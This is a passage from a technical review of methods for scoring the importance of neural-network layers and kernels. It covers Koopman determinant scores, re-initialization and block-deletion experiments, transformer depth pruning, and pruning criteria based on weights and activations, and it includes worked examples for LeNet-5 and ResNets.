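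*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but not necessary. It points out that networks can also compute the same function with different weights in other ways, and that invariance to rescaling alone doesn't make a measure sound. This position is reasonable for a measure that only has to predict which of many similarly trained networks will do well on new data, but it is harder to defend for a measure of credit. Liang and colleagues reject backpropagation partly because its derivatives don't describe a block's contribution to the whole network's function, and rescaling leaves that function unchanged.

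One could also rescale every network to a standard form before computing determinants, but the choice of form can determine how the layers rank. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) describe one such form, in which the incoming weights of every unit have norm 1, except at the output. In the network 3 × ReLU(2x), setting the incoming weight to 1 gives the two layers weights of 1 and 6, while setting the outgoing weight to 1 gives them weights of 6 and 1.

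A better defense of the LeNet-5 result is that the 1998 network doesn't use ReLU. Its squashing function is a scaled version of tanh, and tanh(2) is 0.96, whereas twice tanh(1) is 1.52. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's therefore changes the network's function, though only slightly if all the inputs to tanh are close to zero. A tanh network's function stays the same if we swap two units or reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and neither operation changes the absolute value of a determinant. However, Liang and colleagues present their method for ReLU and sigmoid networks as well as tanh networks.

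### Volume and usefulness

Liang and colleagues justify the determinant by noting that it is the factor by which a block changes volumes. But a layer can change volumes without doing anything useful. A layer that doubles each of its ten inputs has a determinant of 1,024, one that halves them has a determinant of about 0.001, and one that returns them unchanged has a determinant of 1. In a ReLU network without biases, each of these layers scales all the outputs by the same factor, so deleting it would not change which output is largest or how any input is classified.

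Volume does have a proven role in another Koopman analysis of neural networks. *Koopman-based generalization bound* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2023) derives an upper limit on a network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Low complexity restricts how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The paper's Koopman operators describe each layer exactly, without a fitted approximation. The determinants of the weight matrices enter through a change of variables in an integral, and larger determinants lower the limit on complexity.

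But the limit also contains the norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The matrices [2 0; 0 2] and [4 0; 0 1] both have determinant 4, but their norms are 2 and 4. If the functions' smoothness parameter is 2, the part of the limit that depends on the weights is 2 for the first matrix and 8 for the second. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore give a reason to care about determinants, but not to use them alone. Their result also concerns performance on new data, not how much each layer contributes to the output.

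### Directions that hardly matter

The matrix [2 0; 0 0.001] has a determinant of 0.002. When a determinant is zero, Liang and colleagues multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. Replacing 0.001 with 0 therefore raises the score from 0.002 to 2, a thousand times higher, although the two matrices are almost the same. The score falls as the second eigenvalue shrinks toward zero, then jumps when that eigenvalue reaches zero.

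This can happen in a ReLU network, where some units may output zero for every input. Such a unit gives the layer's matrix a row of zeros, which triggers the special rule. A unit that is almost always zero gives it a row of tiny numbers and can bring the score close to zero. The rule also doesn't clearly define a score for the matrix [0 1; 0 0], which passes its second input to its first output, because the matrix has no nonzero eigenvalues to multiply.

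The rectangular formula has a similar weakness. It equals the product of the matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. A few tiny factors can make the product small even if the network hardly uses those directions.

Sugishita, Kinjo and Ohkubo (2024), in *Extraction of nonlinearity in neural networks with Koopman operator*, found a matrix with many such directions. Their MNIST network had the same layer sizes as Kimura and Ohkubo's, and they also replaced its nonlinear part with one fitted matrix. About ten of the matrix's 20 singular values accounted for 99% of their total, and keeping more than ten made little difference to the network's accuracy. A product of all 20 would give the ten or so that could be dropped as much influence as the rest.

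Liang and colleagues could best reply with their proposed shortcut, which uses principal component analysis. It would remove many of the tiny factors, but someone has to decide how many directions to keep, and that choice can change which layer scores higher. Suppose one layer stretches its three main directions by 4, 2 and 0.5, and another stretches them by 3, 3 and 1. The first layer scores higher if only the largest stretch is kept (4 against 3), but the second scores higher if the largest two are kept and multiplied (9 against 8).

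| Directions kept | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |

The first layer gets more credit than the second if we keep one direction, but less if we keep two or three. Liang and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing how many directions to keep.

### Pooling and width

A plain average-pooling layer replaces each block of four numbers with their mean. Its matrix has one row per output, with four entries of ¼ and zeros elsewhere, so each row has length √(4 × 1/16) = ½. The blocks don't overlap, so the rows are perpendicular and the layer's score is the product of their lengths. S2 has 1,176 outputs, so its score is (½)¹¹⁷⁶, or about 10⁻³⁵⁴, before any training. S4 does the same with 400 outputs, so its score is about 10⁻¹²⁰.

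These numbers are also awkward to compute. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplied S2's factors directly would return zero. Working with logarithms would avoid this.

The other layers' scores depend on their widths in the same way, because the product has as many factors as the layer has inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer. The table shows what the scores would be if every layer except the pooling layers stretched all its directions equally, first by 1.1 and then by 0.9. Real layers have unequal factors, but using equal ones makes the effect of width easy to see.

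| Layer | Number of factors | Score if each factor is 1.1 | Score if each factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, convolution | 1,024 | 10⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| C3, convolution | 1,176 | 10⁴⁹ | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| C5, dense in effect | 120 | 93,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| F6, dense | 84 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Output | 10 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| S2, plain averaging | 1,176 | 10⁻³⁵⁴ | 10⁻³⁵⁴ |
| S4, plain averaging | 400 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 10⁻¹²⁰ |

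With a factor of 1.1, convolution layers rank first, dense layers second and pooling layers last. Liang and colleagues report the same ranking, but here it comes entirely from the widths and the averaging. With a factor of 0.9, the dense layers move ahead of the convolution layers, but pooling stays last. F6 could rank below S2 only if it shrank its directions to less than 0.0001 of their size on average. C3 has as many factors as S2, so it would rank below S2 only if the geometric mean of its factors were below ½.

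With plain averaging, the method almost guarantees that pooling comes last. The pooling layers in the 1998 network instead multiply the sum of four numbers by a trainable coefficient. If we ignore the squashing function, a coefficient of 0.25 gives plain averaging, 0.5 gives S2 a score of exactly 1, and 0.6 gives it a score of about 10⁹³. Liang and colleagues cite the 1998 network but don't say whether their version kept these coefficients. Scoring an untrained LeNet-5 would show how much of the ranking exists before training.

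Plain averaging also brings back the rescaling problem, even in networks with tanh or sigmoid. Suppose S2 has no squashing function of its own, as in the modern textbook version of LeNet. If S2 adds the four numbers instead of averaging them, and we divide C3's weights by 4 to compensate, the network's function stays the same. But each row of S2's matrix now has length 2, so S2's score rises from 10⁻³⁵⁴ to 10³⁵⁴, while C3's score falls by a factor of 10⁷⁰⁸.

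One could repair this by taking the geometric mean of the factors instead of their product. S2 and S4 would then both score ½, and wide layers would have no automatic advantage. But the score would still depend on arbitrary scaling, since replacing averages with sums in the pooling layers would raise their scores from ½ to 2.

### From low sensitivity to high credit

For square matrices, the derivation gives block i a sensitivity equal to the product of all the other blocks' determinants, raised to the power n. Multiplying the other determinants by block i's own gives the determinant of the whole network, which is the same for every block. Low sensitivity therefore means only that a block has a large determinant compared with the others, and is not separate evidence that the block contributes more.

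We can treat the factors of the earlier product a × b, with a = 3 and b = 2, as a chain of two one-number blocks. The method then gives them credits of 3 and 2, although their leave-one-out scores are equal and so are their shares.

Liang and colleagues appeal to backpropagation to support the inversion, but they don't derive the claim or cite a source for it. They may mean that a large derivative of the loss marks a weight that still needs correction. That idea concerns errors, but the product of the blocks' matrices doesn't include a loss.

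Dropping the exponent n preserves the ranking if all blocks have the same width. Blocks of different widths may have different exponents, and dropping those can change the ranking. For example, 2 is larger than 1.5, but 2¹⁰ (1,024) is smaller than 1.5²⁰ (about 3,300).

In LeNet-5, the different widths cause a more basic failure. The matrix of the whole network has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 entries, and F6's matrix has 84 × 120 = 10,080. But a change in F6 can affect the network only through F6's 120 inputs and the network's 10 outputs, so it can change the network's matrix in at most 1,200 independent ways. The Jacobian therefore maps most of the directions in which F6 could change to zero, and its rectangular determinant is zero. If credit were the inverse of sensitivity, F6's credit would be infinite, and so would C5's. Liang and colleagues avoid this by computing credit from each layer's own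 matrix, but the derivation then no longer supports the score.

### Kernels that work side by side

The kernels in a layer work in parallel, so their volume factors don't combine by the formula for a chain of blocks. For example, two kernels that multiply a single input by 3 and by 4 give the layer a volume factor of 5, whereas the product of their own factors is 12 and the sum is 7.

Liang and colleagues could instead define a kernel's credit as the change in the layer's volume factor when the kernel is missing. In the example, removing the first kernel lowers the factor from 5 to 4, and removing the second lowers it to 3. This definition is coherent, but it still doesn't account for what the next layer does with the feature maps. If C3 gave one of the maps a weight of zero everywhere, that map's kernel would contribute nothing to the network's output, but its credit wouldn't change. Asiaee's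 second score handles this case correctly because it includes the outgoing weights.

### Fitting a layer to its own output

When the method feeds F6 its own output for 168 steps, only the first step uses an input that F6 would normally receive. How much the other 167 steps affect the fit depends on whether the numbers grow or shrink. If they grow by 10% per step, the last snapshot is about nine million times as large as the first. Because the fit minimizes squared errors, the late snapshots would almost completely determine the matrix. If the numbers halve at every step, the first step carries about three quarters of the total weight.

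The second case would be a good defense of the procedure, but the layer alone doesn't determine which case applies. Multiplying the random matrix B by 10 divides the entries of the added layer by 10, which can turn growth into shrinkage. Unlike a squashing function, ReLU puts no upper limit on the growth.

Repeated application makes more sense in networks that normally apply the same operation repeatedly. *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (2021) fits Koopman matrices to networks that process a sequence step by step and update a hidden state each time, so the hidden states already form a time series.

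*Neural Functional Alignment Space* (2026) treats a network's successive layers as time steps and fits a single DMD matrix to their outputs. It takes eigenvalues with magnitudes above 1 as signs of amplification and those with magnitudes below 1 as signs of decay. It justifies this approach for networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the outputs change gradually from layer to layer. LeNet-5 has no residual connections, and its layers vary widely in size.

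*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) computes the network's derivatives around a given input instead of using a time series, so it needs no artificial snapshots. The resulting matrices describe how hidden units respond to small changes near that input. They can differ from one image to the next, so a single ranking for the whole network would require combining them.

### Can a matrix replace trained layers?

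Sugishita and colleagues replaced the four nonlinear layers of their MNIST network with matrices that used different dictionaries, and measured how many test digits the altered network classified correctly. One of the cases they tested is close to plain DMD.

| Dictionary | Functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and the 20 coordinates | 21 | 79.71% |
| Products up to second degree | 231 | 93.54% |
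| Products up to third degree | 1,771 | 95.67% |
| Bell-shaped functions and the coordinates | 1,771 | 96.01% |
| Original network | – | 95.62% |

The first dictionary differs from DMD's only by the constant, and it loses about 16 percentage points. The richer dictionaries match the original network, but the determinants of their matrices would describe volumes in a space of 231 or 1,771 functions rather than in the space of the layer's own numbers.

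A matrix can also give high accuracy without reproducing the layers correctly. Sugishita and colleagues show examples in which the network chose the right digit even though the matrix predicted several hidden values badly, because only the largest output matters for classification. A determinant depends on the whole matrix, including parts that never affect which output is largest. Replacement accuracy is therefore a useful minimum test for the Koopman method, but passing it wouldn't validate the determinants.

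Kimura and Ohkubo's results support the same conclusion. Their matrices were trained to imitate a network's outputs while also learning from the correct labels. With 1,771 functions, a matrix reached 96.77% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.88% for the network it imitated. The matrix had apparently learned something that the network hadn't, so its accuracy does not measure how faithfully it describes the network. Matrices trained to imitate ResNet18, a larger convolutional network, remained less accurate than that network.

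Aswani and colleagues replaced single layers with a matrix and found that the loss of accuracy varied widely between layers. In a small network that classified points in a yin-yang pattern with 98.4% accuracy, replacing one of the three hidden layers lowered accuracy to 91.3%, 75.8% or 97.3%, depending on the layer. They suggest that a larger drop means the layer performs a more complex transformation. The drop itself could serve as a score for layers, but it would measure how hard a layer is to imitate with a matrix, not how much the layer contributes.

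Their work also gives a reason to distrust determinants from DMD. When they fitted DMD to the same layer of their MNIST network with more examples, or with more earlier states in each snapshot, the sizes of the eigenvalues changed. The determinant of a square matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so a layer's score could change with these settings even if the layer doesn't.

### Koopman scores based on training

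Redman, Kevrekidis and colleagues (2021), in *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, used Koopman operators to decide which weights to delete, but their operator describes how the weights change during training. They recorded all the weights after successive training steps and split the changes into modes, each of which grows, shrinks or stays constant. They used the constant mode to predict the values at which the weights would settle. Their main method deletes the weights whose predicted values are closest to zero.

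Near the end of training, the weights have almost reached their final values, so this method should delete nearly the same weights as magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest. Redman and colleagues confirmed this on a convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet-20, a network for small color photographs. The two methods gave almost identical accuracy. During roughly the first ten passes through the training data, they also agreed on more than 95% of the weights to keep in ResNet-20, even when they kept only one weight in 64.

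The survey *Koopman operator theory* describes this work as the first justification of magnitude pruning's robustness in terms of operators. The work doesn't support the scores for LeNet-5, because it ranks individual weights by their predicted size and doesn't use determinants of layers. Because it agrees closely with magnitude pruning, it also shares the problem of scale. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer and halving the next can change which weights are smallest without changing the function.

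## What happens when a whole layer is reset or removed?

A Koopman score comes from a layer's own matrix. A more direct test is to change one layer of the trained network, leave the other layers as they are, and measure how many more test images the network misclassifies.

Re-initialization restores a layer's random starting weights, which tests whether the network needs what the layer learned. Re-randomization draws new random weights from the same distribution, which tests whether any weights from that distribution would work. Deletion removes the layer and passes its input straight to the next layer, which tests whether the network needs the layer's computation at all.

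Deleting a layer works only if its output is the same size as its input, which rules out every layer of the 1998 LeNet-5. Re-initializing a layer works whenever it has trainable weights and someone saved their initial values. Re-initialization would have been a practical check on the ranking that Liang and colleagues reported.

### Layers that can return to their starting weights

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, applied both resets to a range of image classifiers without retraining them. They call a layer "critical" if resetting it ruins the network's accuracy and "ambient" if accuracy hardly changes. They set no fixed threshold because the contrast between the two groups was usually sharp. In the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) renamed the ambient layers "robust".

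The simplest network tested has three dense layers of 256 ReLU units and an output layer, trained on MNIST. Re-randomizing any one of its layers reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. But resetting a layer to its starting weights seriously reduced accuracy only for the first layer, and had little effect for the others.

This can happen in a network with one weight per layer. Suppose its output is w₂ × w₁ × x, and the correct output is positive whenever x is positive. Before training, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is −1. Training changes w₁ to −3 and w₂ to −1.2, so the output becomes 3.6x.

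| Change to the trained network | Output | Sign correct? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6x | Yes |
| Reset w₂ to −1 | 3x | Yes |
| Draw a new w₂, say 0.8 | −2.4x | No |
| Reset w₁ to 0.5 | −0.6x | No |

The first layer has adapted to the negative weight that the second layer happened to start with, so the network needs a negative weight there even though it doesn't need the second layer's training. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that the upper layers of a wide network act as random projections, which are fixed random mixtures of their inputs. We therefore can't necessarily delete an ambient layer.

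A layer's robustness to re-initialization also depends on the network's width and the task. When Zhang and colleagues made the dense layers wider, the layers above the first became more robust. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. They conclude that a large network trained on an easy task leaves much of its capacity unused. A layer's importance under this test therefore depends partly on how much spare capacity the network around it has.

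### Early layers, and the first blocks of each stage

VGG networks are chains of convolution layers followed by dense layers. On CIFAR-10, more of their layers were critical than in the MNIST network, but the pattern was similar, and layers near the input were sensitive while those near the output were robust.

A layer's position in the chain could explain the VGG result just as well as its type. The MNIST network shows the same pattern with no convolution layers, so the VGG result is not clear evidence for giving convolution layers more credit than dense ones.

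ResNets consist of residual blocks, each containing a few convolution layers. A skip connection carries the block's input around these layers and adds it to their output. The blocks form stages, usually four. At the start of a new stage, the feature maps shrink and their number doubles, so the first block's skip connection has to transform its input instead of copying it.

In these networks, Zhang and colleagues found critical blocks spread across the whole depth. They describe each stage as behaving like a small VGG, with its sensitive part at the beginning. Blocks that tolerated re-initialization also tolerated re-randomization, unlike the upper layers of the MNIST network. This is probably because the input copied through the skip connection dominates the block's output, so the random weights disturb it only slightly. The final dense layer, which has no skip connection, tolerated only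 re-initialization.

Most of these networks were trained without batch normalization, which standardizes the numbers inside a network, and without weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. This made them less accurate than usual. With both techniques, ResNet-50's error on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell from about 35% to 25%, and the differences between layers remained clear.

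The importance of early layers appears to come from training as well as from the architecture. *Layers Matter* (2026) computed a sensitivity score for each layer of ResNet-50 before training and found that it rose steadily from about 301 at the first layer to about 127,000 at the last. After training, the order reversed. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related control for a different property, how well a layer's input can be reconstructed from its output. It compares each trained convolution layer with a random one on the same image patches and finds that the effect of training varies between models.

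### ResNet-50 in numbers

Zhang and colleagues reset one residual block at a time and averaged the resulting error rates. They also trained two versions of the network from scratch, one with the same blocks frozen at their random weights and one without those blocks.

| Network and dataset | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
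| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87 ± 0.50% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84 ± 2.10% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

Resetting a block of ResNet-50 lowers accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on ImageNet. These averages exclude the first block of each stage, so they leave out many of the blocks most likely to be critical. The standard deviation on ImageNet is also large, so the effect of resetting a particular block may be far from the average.

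The drop in performance per block is smaller in deeper networks. On ImageNet, it is 3.8 points in ResNet-50, 1.1 in ResNet-101 and 0.7 in ResNet-152. A block can therefore lose credit because the network contains more blocks like it.

The last column has the same value for all three networks on each dataset because only the first block of each stage is left, which makes the three architectures identical. This small network is less than one point worse than the full ones on CIFAR-10, but about 7 to 10 points worse on ImageNet, where even frozen random blocks help the two deeper networks.

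### The choice of what to measure

Counting errors misses changes that don't alter the winning category, such as a fall in the correct category's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) randomizes one layer at a time and measures the angle between the lists of probabilities before and after. On this measure, most layers fall between ambient and critical. For a few layers in some models, the result varied so much between random draws that the standard error reached 45%, which is a reason to repeat any such test with several draws.

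A reset can even improve a network. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) rewound single layers to earlier points in training. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, rewinding the last layer recovered much of the test accuracy the network had lost during training. That layer's later training had lowered accuracy on new images, although it may have helped on the training images.

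*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) tested whether the last layers memorize individual examples. It used training images with wrong labels, which a network can only get "right" by memorizing them. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on these images. The layers that mattered for them were spread across the network and resembled those critical for correctly labeled images.

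### Why distance from the starting weights is a poor guide

Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how much a layer's weights had changed during training and the effect of resetting that layer. They measured both the root-mean-square change in the weights and the largest single change. For the MNIST network, they also considered whether early layers matter more because gradients can grow on their way back from the output and give those layers larger updates. In that case they would have expected importance to decline gradually from layer to layer, but it dropped sharply after the first.

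The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose a layer has two weights and its second input is always zero. Moving the second weight by 5 doesn't affect the output, but moving the first from 1 to −1, a distance of only 2, flips the output's sign.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. In VGG16, a layer's importance corresponded to the root-mean-square distance but not to the largest change. In ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found a weak relation, which became less clear when they trained with batch normalization and weight decay. In some of these networks, rewinding a layer to its weights after one pass through the training data did more harm than rewinding it to its starting weights.

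*The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2019) repeated the test on ResNet-18, resetting individual convolution layers instead of whole blocks. One convolution layer in the first block of the second stage was clearly critical, while most others were not. Neither the singular values of a layer's weights nor the largest factor by which its change in weights could stretch an input separated the critical layers from the others. This is a reason to be cautious about scores that depend only on how strongly a layer stretches its inputs, though it doesn't directly refute the Koopman scores, which use the singular values of fitted matrices instead.

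Chatterji and colleagues propose a measure that does use the network's errors. They move a layer's weights along a straight line from their trained values back toward their starting values, and add random noise at each point. If d is the total distance, α the fraction of it that remains, and σ the size of the noise, the layer's criticality is the smallest value of

α²d² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit. A layer scores low if it can go most of the way back and still tolerate a lot of noise. With d = 10, a layer that tolerates α = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 scores 4. A layer that has moved equally far but tolerates only α = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 scores 8,100. The sum over all layers ranked architectures by their performance on new data better than earlier measures did.

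### Why ambient layers can't all be reset together

In a dense MNIST network with five hidden layers, each layer above the first was robust to being reset on its own. When Zhang and colleagues reset all of these layers at once, the network failed. Resetting every other layer worked much better, so about half of the layers could return to their starting weights together. The deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 also failed when all blocks except the first of each stage were reset, but they did much better when only every other block was reset.

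This could happen because the layers are redundant, like the two kernels that respond to the same stroke of the 7, or because the damage accumulates. If the correct category leads by 5 points and each reset reduces the lead by 1, any single reset is harmless but six together change the answer. A trained layer between two reset ones might also correct some of the disturbance, which would explain why alternating resets do less damage. Zhang and colleagues don't determine which mechanism is at work.

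ResNet-50 reached an error of 11.74% on CIFAR-10 when 12 of its 16 blocks kept their random weights throughout training, so the task doesn't require learned weights in all those blocks. But once the blocks have trained together, they depend on one another's learned weights, so layers that are individually ambient can't necessarily be reset together.

### Deleting residual blocks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from two networks trained on CIFAR-10. They gave every layer of a 15-layer VGG network 128 channels so that the sizes would still match after a deletion. Removing any layer reduced its accuracy to chance. In a ResNet with 54 blocks, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference, except for the blocks that shrink the feature maps, where the effect was modest.

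Skip connections make the difference. If y₀ enters two successive residual blocks, f₁ and f₂, the result is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

Deleting the first block of a residual network leaves y₀ + f₂(y₀), so the second block still receives y₀, which was part of its normal input. In a plain chain, y₂ = f₂(f₁(y₀)), so deleting f₁ gives f₂ an input it never received during training.

Veit and colleagues describe a ResNet as a collection of paths, each of which goes through some blocks and skips the rest. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. Most paths in their 54-block network go through about 27 blocks, but during training almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

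These shorter paths are more likely to survive deletion. After ten blocks are deleted, about 10% of the paths through exactly ten blocks survive, compared with 0.035% of those through 27. Veit and colleagues found that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks, and compare this to removing members from an ensemble, a group of models that vote. They call the loss of accuracy after ten deletions slight, but the error rose from 6.1% for the full network to around 20%. After 20 deletions, accuracy fell severely.

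Swapping pairs of blocks in a ResNet also raised the error smoothly with the amount of reordering. Neighboring blocks evidently don't depend on a strict sequence the way VGG's layers do. *On residual network depth* (2025) has since derived an explicit formula for the ensemble a ResNet contains.

### Do the blocks act independently?

The picture of separate paths is limited because the term f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) splits into f₂(y₀) and f₂(f₁(y₀)) only if f₂ is linear, and residual blocks are not. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the joint effects of blocks directly. It tested ResNet-18 with all 256 combinations of its eight residual blocks switched on or off, and ResNet-34 with all 65,536 combinations of its 16 blocks.

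They then divided each output into the effects of single blocks and the interactions between blocks. Suppose the score for "cat" is 1 with no blocks, 2 with block A, 3 with block B, and 10 with both. A's own effect is 1, B's is 2, and their interaction is the remaining 10 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 6. For larger groups, the interaction is what remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups.

Yan and colleagues squared these effects and added them up by group size. The sum was largest for groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. In ResNet-18, groups of up to three blocks accounted for about 14% of the total across all sizes, and groups of four to six for 72%.

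An interaction among five blocks adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so it tends to be large even if the outputs are unrelated. If all 256 outputs were independent random numbers with the same variance, groups of four to six would also account for 72% of the expected total, and groups of up to three for 9%. The peak is therefore weak evidence that five blocks work together in some special way. It does show that we can't predict the network's output by adding up the individual effects of its blocks.

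The result is compatible with the small effect of deleting one block from a deep ResNet, since that deletion leaves a network close to the full one, while most of the 256 combinations are far from it. Yan and colleagues also used much shallower networks than the one with 54 blocks. When they multiplied the output of every residual branch in ResNet-18 by 0.8, the predicted category changed for 27% of images, so small changes to all blocks can matter even where a large change to one does not.

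Yan and colleagues also found that the largest effects varied with the image. Nearly all images shared a core set of these effects, and images of the same category had more of them in common than images of different categories. A single ranking of blocks describes this core better than it describes the effects for any one image.

### Vision transformers

Recent work shows that skip connections don't guarantee robustness. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them in blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which exchanges information between patches, and a dense sublayer, both with skip connections. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed the blocks whose outputs were most similar to their inputs and tested the networks on ImageNet without retraining.

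Removing one of ViT-Base's 12 blocks lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing four lowered it from 80.3% to 3.3%. DeiT-Base, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, tolerated roughly twice as many removals. DINOv2, with 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after losing ten. Depth probably helps, but the difference between ViT and DeiT shows that a block's importance also depends on how the network was trained.

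Removing individual sublayers can do more damage than removing whole blocks, even though each block contains both an attention and a dense sublayer. DINOv2 kept only 83.7% of its accuracy after losing ten attention sublayers and 89.5% after losing ten dense ones. The comparison with removing ten blocks isn't exact, because the sublayers didn't necessarily come from the same blocks. Still, a sublayer may depend on the other one in its block, so removing both could be safer than leaving one with unfamiliar input. Attention sublayers are consistently easier to remove than dense ones in language models, according to earlier work cited by Viespoli and Nanni, but in vision transformers this varies from one model to another.

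Similarity between a layer's input and output can suggest which layers to remove, but the removal still has to be tested. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) points out that similar representations don't establish that a layer is redundant. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar layers could replace each other. They divided a smaller DINOv2 model into a few groups of successive layers with similar outputs. Replacing a layer with another from its own group preserved accuracy, but using one from a different group made the model collapse. They also trained a network that applies just two blocks repeatedly, and it recovered 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet. A layer's computation can therefore be necessary even when its weights are not, because a neighboring layer's weights can perform the same computation.

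Results also depend on whether a test measures a layer's direct contribution to the output or its effect on later layers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer designed to show each layer's direct contribution to the classification. The final layers contributed most, and removing layers gave consistent results. In VGG, by contrast, the early layers were the critical ones under re-initialization. An early layer in a plain chain contributes nothing directly to the network's output, but every later layer depends on what it produces.

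## How are kernels scored from weights, activations and gradients?

Deleting a kernel and measuring how much worse the network performs tests the kernel's importance directly, but each test requires running the altered network on many images, and VGG-16 has 4,224 kernels in its convolution layers. Pruning, which deletes the least important parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, usually rescores the kernels as it removes them. Researchers therefore look for scores they can compute for all kernels at once, from the weights, the feature maps or the gradients from backpropagation.

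### Three kernels and two opposite rankings

Suppose three kernels, A, B and C, feed a single output. For simplicity, we represent each kernel's feature map by its mean activation. The output is the sum of these means, each multiplied by an outgoing weight, so the gradient of the output with respect to each mean is its outgoing weight.

| Score | A | B | C | Ranking by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
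| Norm of the kernel's weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B |
| Mean activation | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Gradient | 0.01 | −4 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Activation × gradient | 0.1 | −2 | 1 | B, C, A |

The output is 0.1 − 2 + 1 = −0.9. A ranks first by norm and by activation because its weights and feature map are large, but the next layer multiplies that map by 0.01. Someone who pruned by either score would delete B and change the output to 1.1, whereas deleting A would change it only to −1. Activation times gradient gives each kernel's exact contribution, including its sign, because the output in this example is linear in the feature maps.

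The gradient alone gives the right ranking here only because of the scale of the numbers. In a ReLU network, dividing A by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000 lowers A's norm to 0.003 and its activation to 0.01, and raises its gradient to 10. A then ranks first by gradient and last by norm and activation, although its activation times gradient is still 0.1.

### The size of the weights

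Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, score a kernel by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

s = Σ |w|.

Li and colleagues score each kernel by the sum of its absolute weights, reasoning that kernels with small weights tend to produce weak feature maps. The score needs no images and takes almost no computation. They compare kernels only within a layer, where all kernels normally have the same number of weights. In layer C3 of the 1998 LeNet-5, however, kernels have 75, 100 or 150 weights depending on how many input maps they use, so the sum would tend to be higher for kernels with more inputs.

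Deleting a kernel also deletes its feature map and the weights that the next layer applied to that map, which changes the scores in the next layer. For example, a kernel there whose weights sum to 5 for that map and 1 for another has a score of 6 before the deletion and 1 after it. Li and colleagues got better accuracy when they left the deleted weights out of the sum, especially when they deleted many kernels.

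After pruning, each network was retrained for a quarter of its original training time. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 lost 34% of its operations and 64% of its parameters, and its error went from 6.75% to 6.60%. ResNet-34 on ImageNet was harder to prune: its error rose from 26.77% to 27.83% when it lost 24% of its operations. Because retraining repairs damage from pruning, these final errors are only weak evidence that the norm picks the right kernels to remove. Accuracy fell quickly when the largest kernels were deleted instead, which supports the norm more directly.

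The first layer of VGG-16 tolerated pruning better than the next few layers did. Removing 80% of its 64 kernels leaves 12, which is still more than the image's three color channels. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting an early VGG layer ruins accuracy. Both results can hold because a network can depend on a layer that has far more kernels than it needs.

The norm's main weakness is that it doesn't reflect what the next layer does with the feature map, as kernel A shows. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) tested the norm on a small LeNet with two convolution layers and three dense ones, trained on CIFAR-10. Without retraining, pruning by weight norm did as badly as pruning at random.

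### The share of zeros

In ReLU networks, some feature maps are zero almost everywhere. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, run a network on N images and count the zeros in each kernel's feature map, which has M positions:

share of zeros = number of zeros / (N × M).

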